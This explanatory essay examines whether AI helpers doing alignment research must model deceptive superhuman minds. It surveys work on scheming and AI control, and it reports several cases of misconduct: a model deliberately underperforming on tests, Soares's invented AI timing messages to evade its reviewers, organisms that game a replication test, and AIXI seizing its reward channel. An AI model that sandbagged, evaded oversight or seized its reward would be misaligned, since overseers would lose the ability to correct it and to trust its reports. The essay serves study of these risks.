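# Does Alignment Research Require Modeling Adversarial Superhuman Minds?

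## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Alignment research studies how to build AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intend, and how to tell whether a given system does. Some of the work is mathematical. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to enter the field, says that any theory that could predict from an AI agent's training what the agent will in effect aim at would be an important advance. In more hands-on work, researchers test models, read the reasoning that the models write out, examine their internal workings and try new training methods.

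AI laboratories hope to hand much of alignment research to AI systems, and one objection to that plan combines two claims. The first is that anticipating how a smarter AI system might deceive people requires a helper that can reason as that system does. The second is that such a helper would itself be dangerous, because it could deceive people in the same ways. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known proponent of the whole argument, but a reader can accept either claim and reject the other.

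Suppose a laboratory has a model, N, which its staff know well, and has just trained a more capable successor, N+1. Before releasing N+1, the staff want to know whether it hides a goal. It produces far more text and code than they can read, so they ask N to write tests, go through the transcripts and report what it finds. N is the helper, the AI system that does the alignment research, and N+1 is the target, the system whose safety is in question. Human testers already do something similar. Apollo Research, an organisation that examines new models for signs of deception, lists its assessments on its *Scheming research* page. In July 2026 it compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming.

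### Strategic deception, scheming and security failure

Strategic deception means deliberately causing false beliefs in others to achieve a goal. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) gives a well-known example. During a test, GPT-4 falsely claimed to have a vision impairment to get a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. The definition excludes a compulsive liar who tells many people unconnected lies, and a model that flatters its users only because its training data contained a lot of flattery.

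Whether a model deceives deliberately depends on why it produces a falsehood. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that falsely tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement for treating anxiety. The model may lack the facts and produce a plausible sentence. It may have the facts but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. Only the last case is strategic, though the sentence is the same in all three. To call a falsehood strategic, Shi and colleagues require evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the listener as a way to advance it, and chooses the falsehood for that reason. These criteria apply whether or not the system is conscious.

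*AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), defines deception more broadly. It counts a signal as deceptive if the receiver ends up with a belief that differs from the sender's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and thereby brings the sender an actual or potential benefit. A system could meet this definition without representing anyone's beliefs, so deception in this sense is weak evidence that it can reason about another mind, which is the ability at issue in the claim.

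Scheming is covertly and strategically pursuing a goal that the developers did not intend. In another of Apollo Research's examples, a company secretly instructs its model to lie to customers. That model is strategically deceptive but not scheming, because it is doing what its designers intended. By contrast, Apollo Research's report on its GPT-5 evaluations describes the model deliberately doing badly on tests to avoid having capabilities removed, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. The testers also found that goals stated in the model's instructions strongly influenced its deceptive behavior. The episode is therefore scheming under test conditions, but weak evidence that GPT-5 carries a goal from one situation to the next. The laboratory fears that N+1 has a lasting goal of this kind.

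Some researchers criticize the vocabulary itself. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with the attempts of the 1970s to teach language to apes, in which researchers relied too much on anecdote and too readily saw human traits in other creatures. The warning applies to N as well as to the staff, since a helper told to look for a schemer may mistake ordinary errors for scheming.

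A security failure occurs when someone exploits a weakness in a system to get a result that its designers meant to rule out. Jailbreaks are the usual example with language models. For instance, a user gets instructions that the model had refused to give by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. The user is the hostile party here, and the model has no plan of its own. Engineers guard against such failures with a security mindset, the habit of asking how someone could make a design fail.

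When a model schemes, the adversary is the model itself, so the disappearance of bad behavior after training doesn't prove that the problem is fixed. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) points out that the training may have removed the scheming or taught the model to conceal it better, and that the two outcomes look the same from outside. Many other faults fade as models improve, but OpenAI expects stronger models to be better at scheming.

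### Capability and disposition

Capability is what a person or system can do when it tries, and disposition is what it tends to do when it is free to choose. A locksmith can open most of the front doors in a town, but the residents feel safe because the locksmith tends to open doors for their owners. Similarly, a good fraud investigator can think of a dozen ways to falsify a set of accounts and spends a career catching people who use them.

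Apollo Research distinguishes between capability and behavior in its assessments of AI models. In August 2024 it judged that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, because the model was poor at reasoning about itself and others while carrying out tasks. By February 2026 it was reporting that GPT-5.3-Codex had near-perfect scores, above the human baselines, on tests of the ability to sabotage AI research. A month later it described the rates of covert deception and sabotage in GPT-5.4 as low and comparable to those of GPT-5.3-Codex. A model can evidently be highly capable of sabotage and still have a low observed rate of misconduct, at least in tests.

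One reading of the second half of the claim is that the skill brings the disposition with it. The essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* attributes to this school of thought the view that there is no "genius engineer who isn't also a genius schemer." Chen and colleagues likewise assert that nobody can remove deception from an advanced system without damaging its core intelligence. Their own analysis is in tension with this, since they trace deception to an incentive and an external trigger as well as capability, and they recommend removing the incentive. If that remedy can work, a system could lose the disposition while keeping the skill.

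On the other, more modest reading, the skill may be dangerous in a system whose disposition nobody can check, even if the skill doesn't determine that disposition. A town that couldn't tell honest locksmiths from burglars would have some reason to fear all of them. Evidence that N has behaved well so far is a better answer to the first reading than to this one.

### Three grades of adversary model

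The first half of the claim depends on what it means to "reason as that system does." An adversary model is any representation of an opponent that someone uses to anticipate it, and such models come in three grades:

- (a) a limit on what the opponent can do;
- (b) a general account of what the opponent would want and try;
- (c) a simulation of the opponent detailed enough to predict its moves.

A limit can be useful even to someone who understands nothing of the opponent's thinking. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a novice playing one of the best chess programs. The novice cannot imagine every move the program might make, but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. The laboratory has a limit of this kind if N+1 runs on a machine with no network connection and cannot alter the logs. Whatever N+1 plans, it must act within those bounds, provided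 they are engineered well enough to hold.

A general account, such as the one in Apollo Research's 2023 article, also includes a model's aims. On this account, a model that has unintended goals and understands that its designers could retrain it or cut off its access to resources will tend to behave well when it perceives close oversight and pursue its own goals when it does not. N could use this to design pairs of tests that differ only in how closely someone appears to be watching. N would not need to know the hidden goal or what N+1 would do in any particular test.

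With a simulation, N could predict which answer N+1 will give to a particular question, or on which line of a long program it will plant a flaw. This grade of modeling comes closest to "thinking like a hostile superhuman mind," and there is a general reason to doubt that a less capable helper could ever have it.

### Vinge's principle

The novelist Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment theory, makes the general claim that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

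Suppose a club player could predict exactly where Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would move in any position. The club player could then make those moves and play as well as Deep Blue. Club players do not play that well, so they cannot predict its every move. The same reasoning applies to N and N+1 in any task where N+1 is clearly better. Requiring N to simulate N+1 move by move therefore means requiring N to be as capable as N+1, and a laboratory with such a helper would have two systems of uncertain loyalty instead of one.

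Before the game starts, however, the club player can predict with great confidence that Deep Blue will win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* is named for this state of mind, in which an observer grows less sure of an agent's next action and more sure of where its actions will lead. *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, gives a more everyday example, in which a local friend drives a visitor to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The visitor has no idea which way the car will turn at each junction, but expects to arrive at the airport because the visitor knows that the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the roads.

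This kind of knowledge is more than an imprecise simulation. Arbital shows why with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. At every turn, a spectator assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The spectator's forecasts of the two players' moves are identical, but the spectator expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. The spectator also interprets unexpected moves differently. If the spectator expected *x* and Deep Blue plays *z*, then Deep Blue estimates a higher chance of winning after *z* than after *x*, and *z* is probably stronger than it looked. If RandomBlue plays *z*, it has probably just drawn a bad move. Being well calibrated about the moves does not give the spectator this knowledge, since someone who knows nothing about chess can be perfectly calibrated by giving each of twenty legal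 moves a probability of 5%.

The same holds when N audits N+1. Suppose N+1 inserts an apparently pointless step into a piece of code. The step is probably a mistake if N+1 is merely unreliable, but it is more likely to have a use that N has not identified if N+1 is competently pursuing something. A general account of N+1's aims therefore gives N a reason to take the step seriously, even though N could not have predicted it.

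The chess game and the drive to the airport are easier than the laboratory's problem in one respect, because the observer knows the aim, whereas the staff are still trying to discover N+1's. Arbital offers a partial answer, which is that an observer can sometimes be surer of an agent's methods than of its goals. Someone who came across a huge alien machine could recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way to move electrical power, and infer an intelligent designer, without knowing what the machine was for. In the same way, N could look for steps that serve almost any hidden goal, such as avoiding retraining or gaining access to more computers. This helps less than one would like, since a system that hides its goal also has a reason to hide those steps.

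The principle also applies to an AI system deciding whether to build a smarter version of itself, a case Fallenstein and Soares (2015) consider in MIRI's *Vingean Reflection*. The system has to reason about its successor in abstract terms, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail it would already be as smart. The standard mathematical model of a rational agent, which weighs every option by its expected value, cannot represent this situation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that for an agent with unlimited reasoning power, knowing that its future self will act rationally amounts to knowing which optimal policy that self will follow. Fallenstein and Soares therefore review work on agents that rely on formal proof. Such an agent tries to prove a statement about all the actions its successor might take, rather than that it will take a particular one. For instance, it might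 try to prove that the successor will take no action without first showing it to be safe. Fallenstein and Soares think it unlikely that real systems would act on proofs alone, but offer the work as the best available model of abstract reasoning about a smarter agent.

Vinge's principle has exceptions, some of which matter to the laboratory. It fails in very simple, closed domains such as noughts and crosses, which nobody can play at a superhuman level because the best play is already known. Extra time can also make up for some lack of ability. Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, on the related difficulty of writing characters cleverer than their author, cites the novelist Larry Niven's observation that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. N could likewise spend a week on a decision that N+1 made in a minute. Niven added that characters of superhuman intelligence remain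 very hard to write, so the extra week would help more where N+1 is faster than N than where it has better ideas.

Another objection, from the post *more on predicting agents*, is that someone who can predict a player may not play as well as that player. A person may correctly predict an opponent's strategy but underrate it and stick to a worse one. The prediction makes it possible to match the opponent, but the person may not use it. If so, a helper might anticipate a particular deception without being equally good at deceiving.

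Finally, the principle concerns prediction without mechanical aid. A reader's comment on Arbital's entry notes that a patient person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and arrive at its exact moves. The laboratory owns N+1, so it can go further and run a copy in as many invented situations as it likes. The copy is an exact simulation, and N needs no special insight to read its output. However, the copy may recognise that a situation is invented. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. N+1 may therefore behave differently in a situation it takes for a test than in one where it believes the consequences are real.

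## The argument step by step, and who holds which premise

Written out in full, the argument against having N audit N+1 has four premises:

1. A scheme for keeping N+1 safe must survive whatever N+1 would find to do against it.
2. Foreseeing what N+1 would find takes the ability to reason as N+1 would.
3. The ability to reason as N+1 would is the capability for strategic deception.
4. A system with that capability is dangerous to rely on.

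If all four premises are true, any helper able to design or judge such a scheme is dangerous to rely on. Yudkowsky comes closest to holding them all. Most other writers in the debate accept some and reject others.

The first premise sets a standard that a laboratory can sometimes meet with the simplest grade of adversary model, a limit on what N+1 can do.

The second premise has two readings. "Reason as N+1 would" may mean predicting N+1's particular moves, which takes a detailed simulation. By Vinge's principle, N would then have to be as capable as N+1, so a weaker helper would be useless whether or not it was dangerous. The phrase may also mean having a general account of what a system with a hidden goal would want and try, which is much less demanding. People have published many such accounts, and the internet text used to train a model probably includes them.

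The third premise is nearly a truism on the simulation reading, since a system that can work out N+1's deceptions in detail has worked out some deceptions. It is far less obvious if the system needs only a general account of how N+1 would reason. Someone may know that a schemer would behave well under observation without being able to keep up a pretence for months in front of staff who can read its reasoning and rerun its decisions. The argument therefore has to use "reason as N+1 would" in the same sense in the second and third premises. A defender who makes the second premise plausible by asking only for a general account needs a separate reason to believe the third.

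The fourth premise is about N and requires no model of N+1. It is also where the argument slides from what N is capable of to what N is disposed to do. The first three premises establish at most what N could do if it tried. To conclude that relying on N is dangerous, a defender has to add either that having the skill makes N inclined to use it, or that nobody can check whether N is so inclined and a mistake would do too much harm. "Dangerous to rely on" covers both additions, so a reader can easily accept one and come away believing the other.

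### Yudkowsky's statement of 2023

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Yudkowsky why human-level AI systems could not do alignment research. Yudkowsky's main answer was that people could not tell a good proposal from a trap. His second answer was about the thinking the work involves. He said an AI that thought as he does would be "among the dangerous kinds", because it would ask how to get more of what it wants, whether it could go outside the box to get it, and how it might reorganise its own thoughts. The person doing the alignment work had thought such thoughts, he said, and he was "skeptical" that the ability to do the work "decouples" from them.

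A few minutes later he said more directly that whatever solves alignment has to know how to take over a system, because it has to stop other things from doing so. That sentence combines the second and third premises.

Yudkowsky's example came from logical decision theory, his work on how an agent should choose when others can predict its reasoning. Suppose a hostile captive offers its captors a design for an AI, and the design looks sound. Once built, the AI becomes superintelligent and reflects on its origins. It realises that the captive foresaw this reflection and designed it in the expectation of a reward, so it rewards the captive. Captors who did not know the theory would have found nothing wrong with the design. Yudkowsky said that he could not do this himself, since it requires predicting the superintelligence. But he had in mind an abstract prediction at the right level of generality,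 which is a general account of the superintelligence rather than a simulation. If the example is sound, a clever enough designer could do great harm without simulating anything. Patel replied that he could not evaluate the example, and Yudkowsky did not demonstrate that such a bargain would work.

Patel's counterexample was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer was brilliant and had political views, but he did the job he was given. Yudkowsky answered that Oppenheimer lacked options, so his compliance is little evidence of what he would have done with better ones. Nobody can arrange the parts of a bomb so that it destroys the world and gives the designer the moon. But an AI keeps making choices after its designer has finished, and the designer can try to shape those choices in its own favour.

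The contrast supports caution about letting N design N+1. It is less relevant to the laboratory's plan, which is for N to write tests and read transcripts. N could do harm by concealing a flaw, but it would have much less opportunity to benefit itself through a test report than through the design of N+1.

Patel also asked why Yudkowsky had not used these skills to take control of the AI race. Yudkowsky said that he had specialised in alignment rather than persuasion, that he was not smart enough, and that he would not have done it because he happens not to be a jerk. With that last reason he separated capability from disposition, at least in his own case. He credited his disposition to science fiction written by people who resembled him, and he does not expect an AI's training to have the same effect. He also agreed that a very smart system known to be aligned with humanity would pose no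 problem.

Yudkowsky thinks that if a helper imitated a hostile mind, the danger would come from the intelligence behind the performance. He rejects the idea that the imitation itself would turn the helper hostile, and earlier in the interview he had mocked the notion that an actor becomes the character he plays. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could train an actress to simulate him successfully "without her going dangerous". In Yudkowsky's view, a mind able to give that performance has begun to reflect on itself, and its own aims may differ from those of the character it plays. He told Patel that this reasoning was "not airtight logic", and it is a conjecture about what happens inside very capable systems.

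A minute or two before Patel raised alignment research, Yudkowsky proposed giving AI systems some adversarial work. Developers could train only some language models to look for security flaws, then have them search a copy of the code that runs the big cloud services, on a computer cut off from all others. He called this an obvious precaution. Looking for flaws takes a security mindset, so he evidently thinks a contained system with one narrow job can have some of an attacker's skill and still be worth using.

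### The book version of 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a fellow MIRI researcher, returned to the subject in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, the online supplement to its eleventh chapter, lists "Can't we just direct AI to solve the problem for us?" among the questions the chapter answers. In their online resources, they argue briefly that solving alignment directly seems to require understanding much more about intelligence, and that human scientists have made little progress on that in seventy years. They add that AI systems that could manage it would be "smart enough to be dangerous, strategic, and deceptive," and that researchers would be very unlikely to tell honest solutions from traps.

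This argument reaches the old conclusion for a different reason. In 2023 the danger came at least partly from the content of the work, which involves thinking about how minds take over systems, but in the 2025 wording it comes from the work's difficulty. A helper has to be extremely capable to succeed, and a system that capable could deceive people whether or not it had ever modeled an adversary. Refuting the second premise would therefore not refute this version. A critic has to show either that much useful alignment research is easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, or that developers can trust some systems capable of the hard parts.

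Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a relatively unintelligent AI could help with interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. But they compare this to learning what goes on inside atoms without yet having a plan for a reactor that doesn't melt down. They therefore argue that weak AI helpers will not finish solving alignment, and that nobody can trust strong ones until it is solved.

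### Deception without a deceptive thought

Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) uses an invented story to argue that a laboratory hoping to avoid all this by training the inclination to deceive out of the helper will find that harder than it looks.

An AI designs experiments for a biology laboratory that humans run. Its training has given it an internal mechanism that detects the beginnings of a deceptive thought and shuts the thought down. One day it puts together an unusually long list of instructions, and the story proceeds as follows:

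- The AI applies a habit that has served it well, which is to simplify a plan and look for flaws in the simple version. It notices that long messages have led to long delays, and extrapolates to a chance of more than 1% that this one will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.
- The real cause of the delays is that people stop to review long messages. The AI has no memory of its messages being rejected, because the developers kept such cases out of its training so that it would not learn to resist interruption.
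- It tries to find out what causes the delays. Whenever this line of thought comes near the human reviewers, the mechanism cuts it off.
- A monitoring process sees that work has stalled and tries another general-purpose habit, translating the problem into an abstract network and searching for a path to the goal. The network includes the reviewers, with numbers for how carefully each one tends to check.
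- The search finds a solution. The AI should wait for a particular weekday and send the long message after a dozen or so short ones.

The AI now has a plan for evading its reviewers. The plan never triggered the mechanism, which had never had to work on abstract networks. Extending it to them might also have damaged the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic. Soares concludes that deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts. If deceiving the operators would serve an AI's objectives, that is a fact about the world, and a system good at finding useful facts may discover it in a way nobody blocked.

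He sees two ways out. Developers could build an AI whose objectives really would not be served by deception. Or they could make sure that the AI never combines its skills in a way that exploits deception's usefulness. He thinks the second option would take a far deeper understanding of the AI's workings than developers who simply penalise deception in training would have.

Soares calls the story fanciful and does not expect real systems to think this way. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, asked why the AI's easiest way round the block would be something as exotic as a network search, and Soares granted that the question was fair. Xu also thought that most people who want non-deceptive AI would train it to report its reasoning faithfully, not just punish deceptive behavior. Soares replied that a model might understand its reasoning perfectly and still have no motive to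 report it.

Selection alone has already produced something like simple deception. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, a reply to Soares, recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms in 2000 and wanted to limit how fast they copied themselves. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that recognised the test, stopped replicating while it lasted, and started again on release, though they had no plans and no idea of Ofria. Making the test harder to recognise did not solve the problem. Ofria eventually succeeded by watching for the unwanted behavior itself and stopping it as it began.

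Both cases count against one defence of helpers, that an AI will be safe if developers keep it away from thoughts about deception. But they do not support the second premise. The AI in Soares's story works on biology and ends up evading its overseers without modeling a hostile mind. If he is right, any capable general-purpose system poses this risk if deception would serve its objectives, and alignment research is only one place the risk might appear. The AI may not even meet Shi and colleagues' criteria for strategic deception, since it represents the reviewers' habits but perhaps not the false belief it will give them.

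### Asking Godzilla for help

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, has an objection to relying on AI helpers that depends very little on how they think. In 2022 he compared plans in which one AI oversees, debates or designs another to asking Godzilla to stop Mega-Godzilla from terrorising Japan. Researchers tend to discuss particular ways such a plan could fail, such as the two monsters making a deal or one turning out much stronger. Wentworth thinks this gives the false impression that the plan would be sound if each of these problems were solved. He argues that a mayor of Tokyo should reject the proposal even without finding a flaw in it, because something unforeseen will go wrong, and the plan has no margin for error to keep one or both monsters from getting loose in the city.

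Readers objected that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts, as when a data centre keeps three copies of a file in case disks fail. Wentworth answered that engineers can use a mathematical theory to prove which errors an error-correcting code will catch, and that AI has no theory of comparable strength. Another reader proposed starting with the equivalent of an ordinary policeman and having each officer train a slightly stronger one. Wentworth thought a chain of a hundred such steps could break in a hundred places. A third suggestion was to set two systems against each other and favour whichever treated people better. Wentworth doubted that humans would have enough influence in such a contest to matter.

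He conceded that oversight by AI might work if researchers could read the systems' internals very well. But he thought success would then come almost entirely from reading the internals, and a plan without the overseeing AI would succeed about as often.

The Godzilla analogy is persuasive about systems that are already dangerous, but it assumes that N is one of them, which the fourth premise is supposed to establish. A model that reads transcripts and has no network access is not obviously that dangerous. Wentworth's position does not depend on the helpers being deceptive. Carlsmith notes that in 2025 Wentworth was happy to grant that early AI systems of transformative usefulness would not be schemers, but remained sceptical about handing alignment research to them.

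### The case for roughly human-level helpers

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, set out the plan that many of these objections address. OpenAI would train models with human feedback, then train models to help people evaluate other models, and finally train models to do alignment research. Leike and his co-authors doubted that anyone would soon find a method that worked at every level of capability. They wanted to build a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can. Human researchers would move from producing research to reviewing it.

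They responded to the worry about dangerous helpers by arguing that the work needs only "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the relevant fields. They expected these to be easier to align than general-purpose or much smarter systems. They also observed that language models, immediately after their initial training, are not independent agents pursuing goals in the world, and that alignment research does not require unrestricted internet access.

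One OpenAI result bears on the second premise. A model trained to criticise summaries helped people find 50% more flaws in them on average. The improvement held even for summaries that humans had deliberately written to be plausible but wrong. A 2022 language model could therefore help expose deliberate deception, though it was nowhere near a superhuman deceiver. The deceivers were human and the task was small, so the result shows only that the second premise is not true of every adversary.

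In the last limitation listed in the same document, OpenAI concedes that even the weakest models able to contribute to the work could be unsafe without proper alignment, in which case the plan would yield little. OpenAI and Yudkowsky thus agreed that the question that mattered was whether such models would be unsafe, but they differed over the likely answer.

Leike developed the case elsewhere. He called the system he wanted a minimum viable product for alignment, using the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he said he did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than humans. He thought aligning the next generation of models would be substantially easier, and hoped each generation would help align the one after. He also maintained that "evaluation is easier than generation"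 for many tasks, including alignment research. That summer OpenAI announced a team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and promised the team a fifth of the company's computing power, but dissolved it in 2024.

Leike himself had noted that much practical alignment research resembles ordinary machine-learning research, so a system good at alignment research might speed up machine-learning research even more. That would leave less time to use the system for alignment.

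Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time a failure would be irreversible. He rejected the separate claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then, and accused Yudkowsky of conflating the two. He also thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong about how useful AI becomes before it is catastrophically dangerous. He expected that AI systems would soon be able to generate ideas, recognise problems with them and propose changes, and that they would do all of this in a small way well before any system could double the pace of AI research.

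Christiano mostly does not dispute the first premise, and his reply depends on timing. He argues that if useful help arrives gradually and early, a laboratory can get much of it from systems that could not successfully deceive anyone for long. Yudkowsky has since answered that safe experiments with weak systems do not change the outlook much. He thinks guessing how to align a dangerous system is too hard, even with some practice on harmless ones, and he does not expect theory alone to succeed either. He advises people to "back off and augment", meaning to stop AI development and make people smarter first.

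### Carlsmith's case for automating the work

Carlsmith gives the fullest defence of AI helpers and concedes more to the other side than OpenAI did. He argues that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work in little time, while human researchers are scarce and slow. He therefore adopts Leike's goal of a system that can safely do alignment research at the level of the best human experts. This goal should be no harder to reach than safe superintelligence, since a safe superintelligence would meet it and weaker systems might too.

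He does not assume that such a system would be too weak to be dangerous. On the contrary, he expects that any AI able to escape human control would also be able to do excellent alignment research, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for its own successors. Yudkowsky argues in the other direction, from usefulness to danger. The two claims are compatible, and if both are true then the two abilities arrive at about the same time. Carlsmith's hopes accordingly rest on what the helper wants and what it has the means to do. He describes three ways in which the project could succeed despite the possibility of scheming:

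- Scheming may simply not arise in the first systems able to do the work, some of which may not need to be agents with long-term goals.
- It may arise, but researchers detect or prevent it, with help from weaker AI systems.
- The helper may be a schemer, and the laboratory may still get safe and useful work from it by checking its output closely and closing off its opportunities to do harm.

Carlsmith finds the last of these "quite scary" and would accept it only as a temporary measure. All three are answers to the fourth premise, so he can pursue any of them while conceding that a good alignment researcher would be capable of deception.

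He would also begin with research whose results people can check by experiment or formal proof, then use it to improve the methods for judging other research, such as arguments about what a future system might do. He reasons that science has a good record of settling questions that experiment or proof can answer, while philosophy and futurism have a poor record of settling theirs. This order also helps with the second premise, because much experimental work requires no foresight about a hostile mind.

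In an appendix, Carlsmith considers the worry that alignment research is especially dangerous because it makes an AI think about human psychology, game theory and computer security. He agrees that this favours narrower scientific work, other things being equal. But to build a helper with no exposure to these subjects, a laboratory would have to abandon the standard practice of training on internet text. Since leading models will have been exposed to them anyway, he judges the additional risk worth taking.

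In a footnote he reports an argument that could connect capability to disposition. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, attributes it to Soares, who broadly endorses it. To do certain kinds of research well, a researcher has to keep asking what they are trying to achieve and why. A person who does this may discover that they care about something different from what they had supposed. An AI could do the same, and nobody has a specific reason to expect it to settle on aims that people like. If this is right, the research itself could change an AI that was harmless when it started. The argument requires only that N reflect on its aims for long enough, not that it think about deception.

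### The premises still in dispute

Few people on either side reject the first premise as a standard for the final, irreversible step. They disagree about how much earlier work has to meet it, and whether lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warning that problems seem especially likely when systems go from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because the range of things they could do, including deceiving people, then expands radically. Developers can test whether lessons carry over by recording which fixes worked on generation N and checking whether they still work on generation N+1. A long run of successes would favour Christiano's view, though it could not rule out a failure at the next step.

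The second premise is too strong if it covers all alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 carried out the later training of an unfinished version of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored close to the released model's 72% on Petri, an automated audit of model behavior. The AI researchers could try hundreds of ideas because each took about thirty minutes on one processor, and they used fixed benchmarks to see which had worked. Without a benchmark they can't measure improvement, and there usually isn't one when a model may be hiding a goal. The useful experiment for that case is to have researchers plant deceptions in a strong model and see whether weaker models can find them. If only models as capable as the strong one succeed, the premise is right about the part of the work that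 matters most to Yudkowsky.

The third premise could be tested by measuring how well the same models detect deception and how well they deceive. The premise would be much stronger if training a model to detect deception reliably made it better at deceiving, and no training method prevented this. It would be much weaker if some models became excellent detectors but remained poor at sustained deception. Neither result would bear on the 2025 argument, which is about how capable a system must be overall to do the work. Testing that argument requires measuring how much of the difficult work systems can do while they still fail tests of their ability to sabotage and conceal. Even if they could do much of it, that period might be brief, because competing laboratories have reason to build more capable models.

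Each version of the fourth premise needs different evidence. If skill brings the inclination to misbehave, then more capable models should misbehave more often when they have a real opportunity, other things being equal. If reflection changes a helper's aims, then comparing copies of N before and after months of research on AI goals should reveal some drift. The more modest version, that nobody can check for the inclination, depends on whether auditors can find hidden goals that other researchers have planted in a model.

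Some doubts about AI helpers would remain even if all four premises were refuted. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, rejects the plan of building a superhuman AI researcher and having it solve alignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a reason for concern that involves no adversary. Suppose honest AI systems doing safety research produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely a new system is to be scheming. Because these systems may share training data and even the same underlying model, they can all make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like stronger evidence than it is. N could then mislead the staff about N+1 without intending to.

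## Which parts of alignment research face an adversary

Alignment research includes tasks as different as proving theorems, retraining a model that flatters its users, and looking for a hidden goal. An AI helper has to anticipate a hostile mind only where something is working against it, so the argument against using AI helpers is stronger for some tasks than for others. People who think nearly all of the work is adversarial usually reason by analogy with computer security.

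### The analogy with computer security

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier once read about SmartWater, a liquid carrying a code unique to its owner, who paints it on valuables to prove ownership. Schneier thought a better idea would be to paint it on someone else's valuables and call the police. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* uses the story to illustrate the habit of mind it recommends to alignment researchers, and explains in logical terms why security work needs it. A bridge builder has to find one design that stands. The designer of a secure system has to find one design against which every attack fails. With ∃ for "there exists" and ∀ for "for all", the two tasks are:

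- bridge: ∃ design such that the design stands
- secure system: ∃ design such that, ∀ attacks, the attack fails

The extra "for all" makes success harder to achieve and to recognise. Drivers who cross a bridge every day confirm that it stands, but a thousand failed attacks on a cipher show only that those thousand failed. A design that is secure against one opponent may be insecure against a cleverer one, who can think of attacks the first could not.

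Although a bridge is supposed to survive every storm, engineers can build it for the worst one in a thousand years. They can estimate how often a storm of a given strength occurs, and that frequency doesn't depend on where the bridge is weak. But an attacker who discovers that one input in a million breaks a system will use that input every time, so its rarity no longer protects anyone.

Arbital's longest example is a machine that performs a dangerous action when it receives a 20-character password. The builder has proved that the program answers only "Yep" or "Nope" and never accepts a wrong password, has inspected the chip under a microscope, and keeps the machine in a fortress. But the proof doesn't cover how long the program takes to answer. The program compares each guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with the right first letter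 takes very slightly longer to reject. If the password uses only lower-case letters, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible passwords. An attacker who times the replies needs at most 26 × 20 = 520 different guesses to find the right one, each repeated often enough to average out the noise.

The remedies Arbital's cryptographer recommends are routine, even though the example seems to support the premise that a defender must think like the attacker. Programmers make every reply take the same time, limit the rate of guesses and never store a password in readable form, without asking whether anyone could exploit the alternative. A programmer who follows the standard practice does not need to rediscover timing attacks, though somebody had to discover them first.

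### An attacker without malice

Arbital argues that the comparison with security applies even when nobody has set out to build an enemy. Its example is AIXI, a theoretical design for a generally intelligent agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Nobody can run AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power, but its definition is precise enough to reason about. It chooses the actions that maximise the number arriving through its reward channel. Hutter imagined that the agent's creators would control that number and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the channel from them.

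An invented example shows when the agent would try to seize the reward channel. Suppose it runs for 1,000 days and receives a reward from 0 to 1 each day. If it does what the programmers want, it receives 0.8 a day, or 800 in total. If it seizes the channel, it receives nothing for the ten days this takes and then 1 a day, or 990 in total. If a failed attempt earns nothing, the agent expects more reward from trying whenever its chance of success exceeds 800/990, or about 81%.

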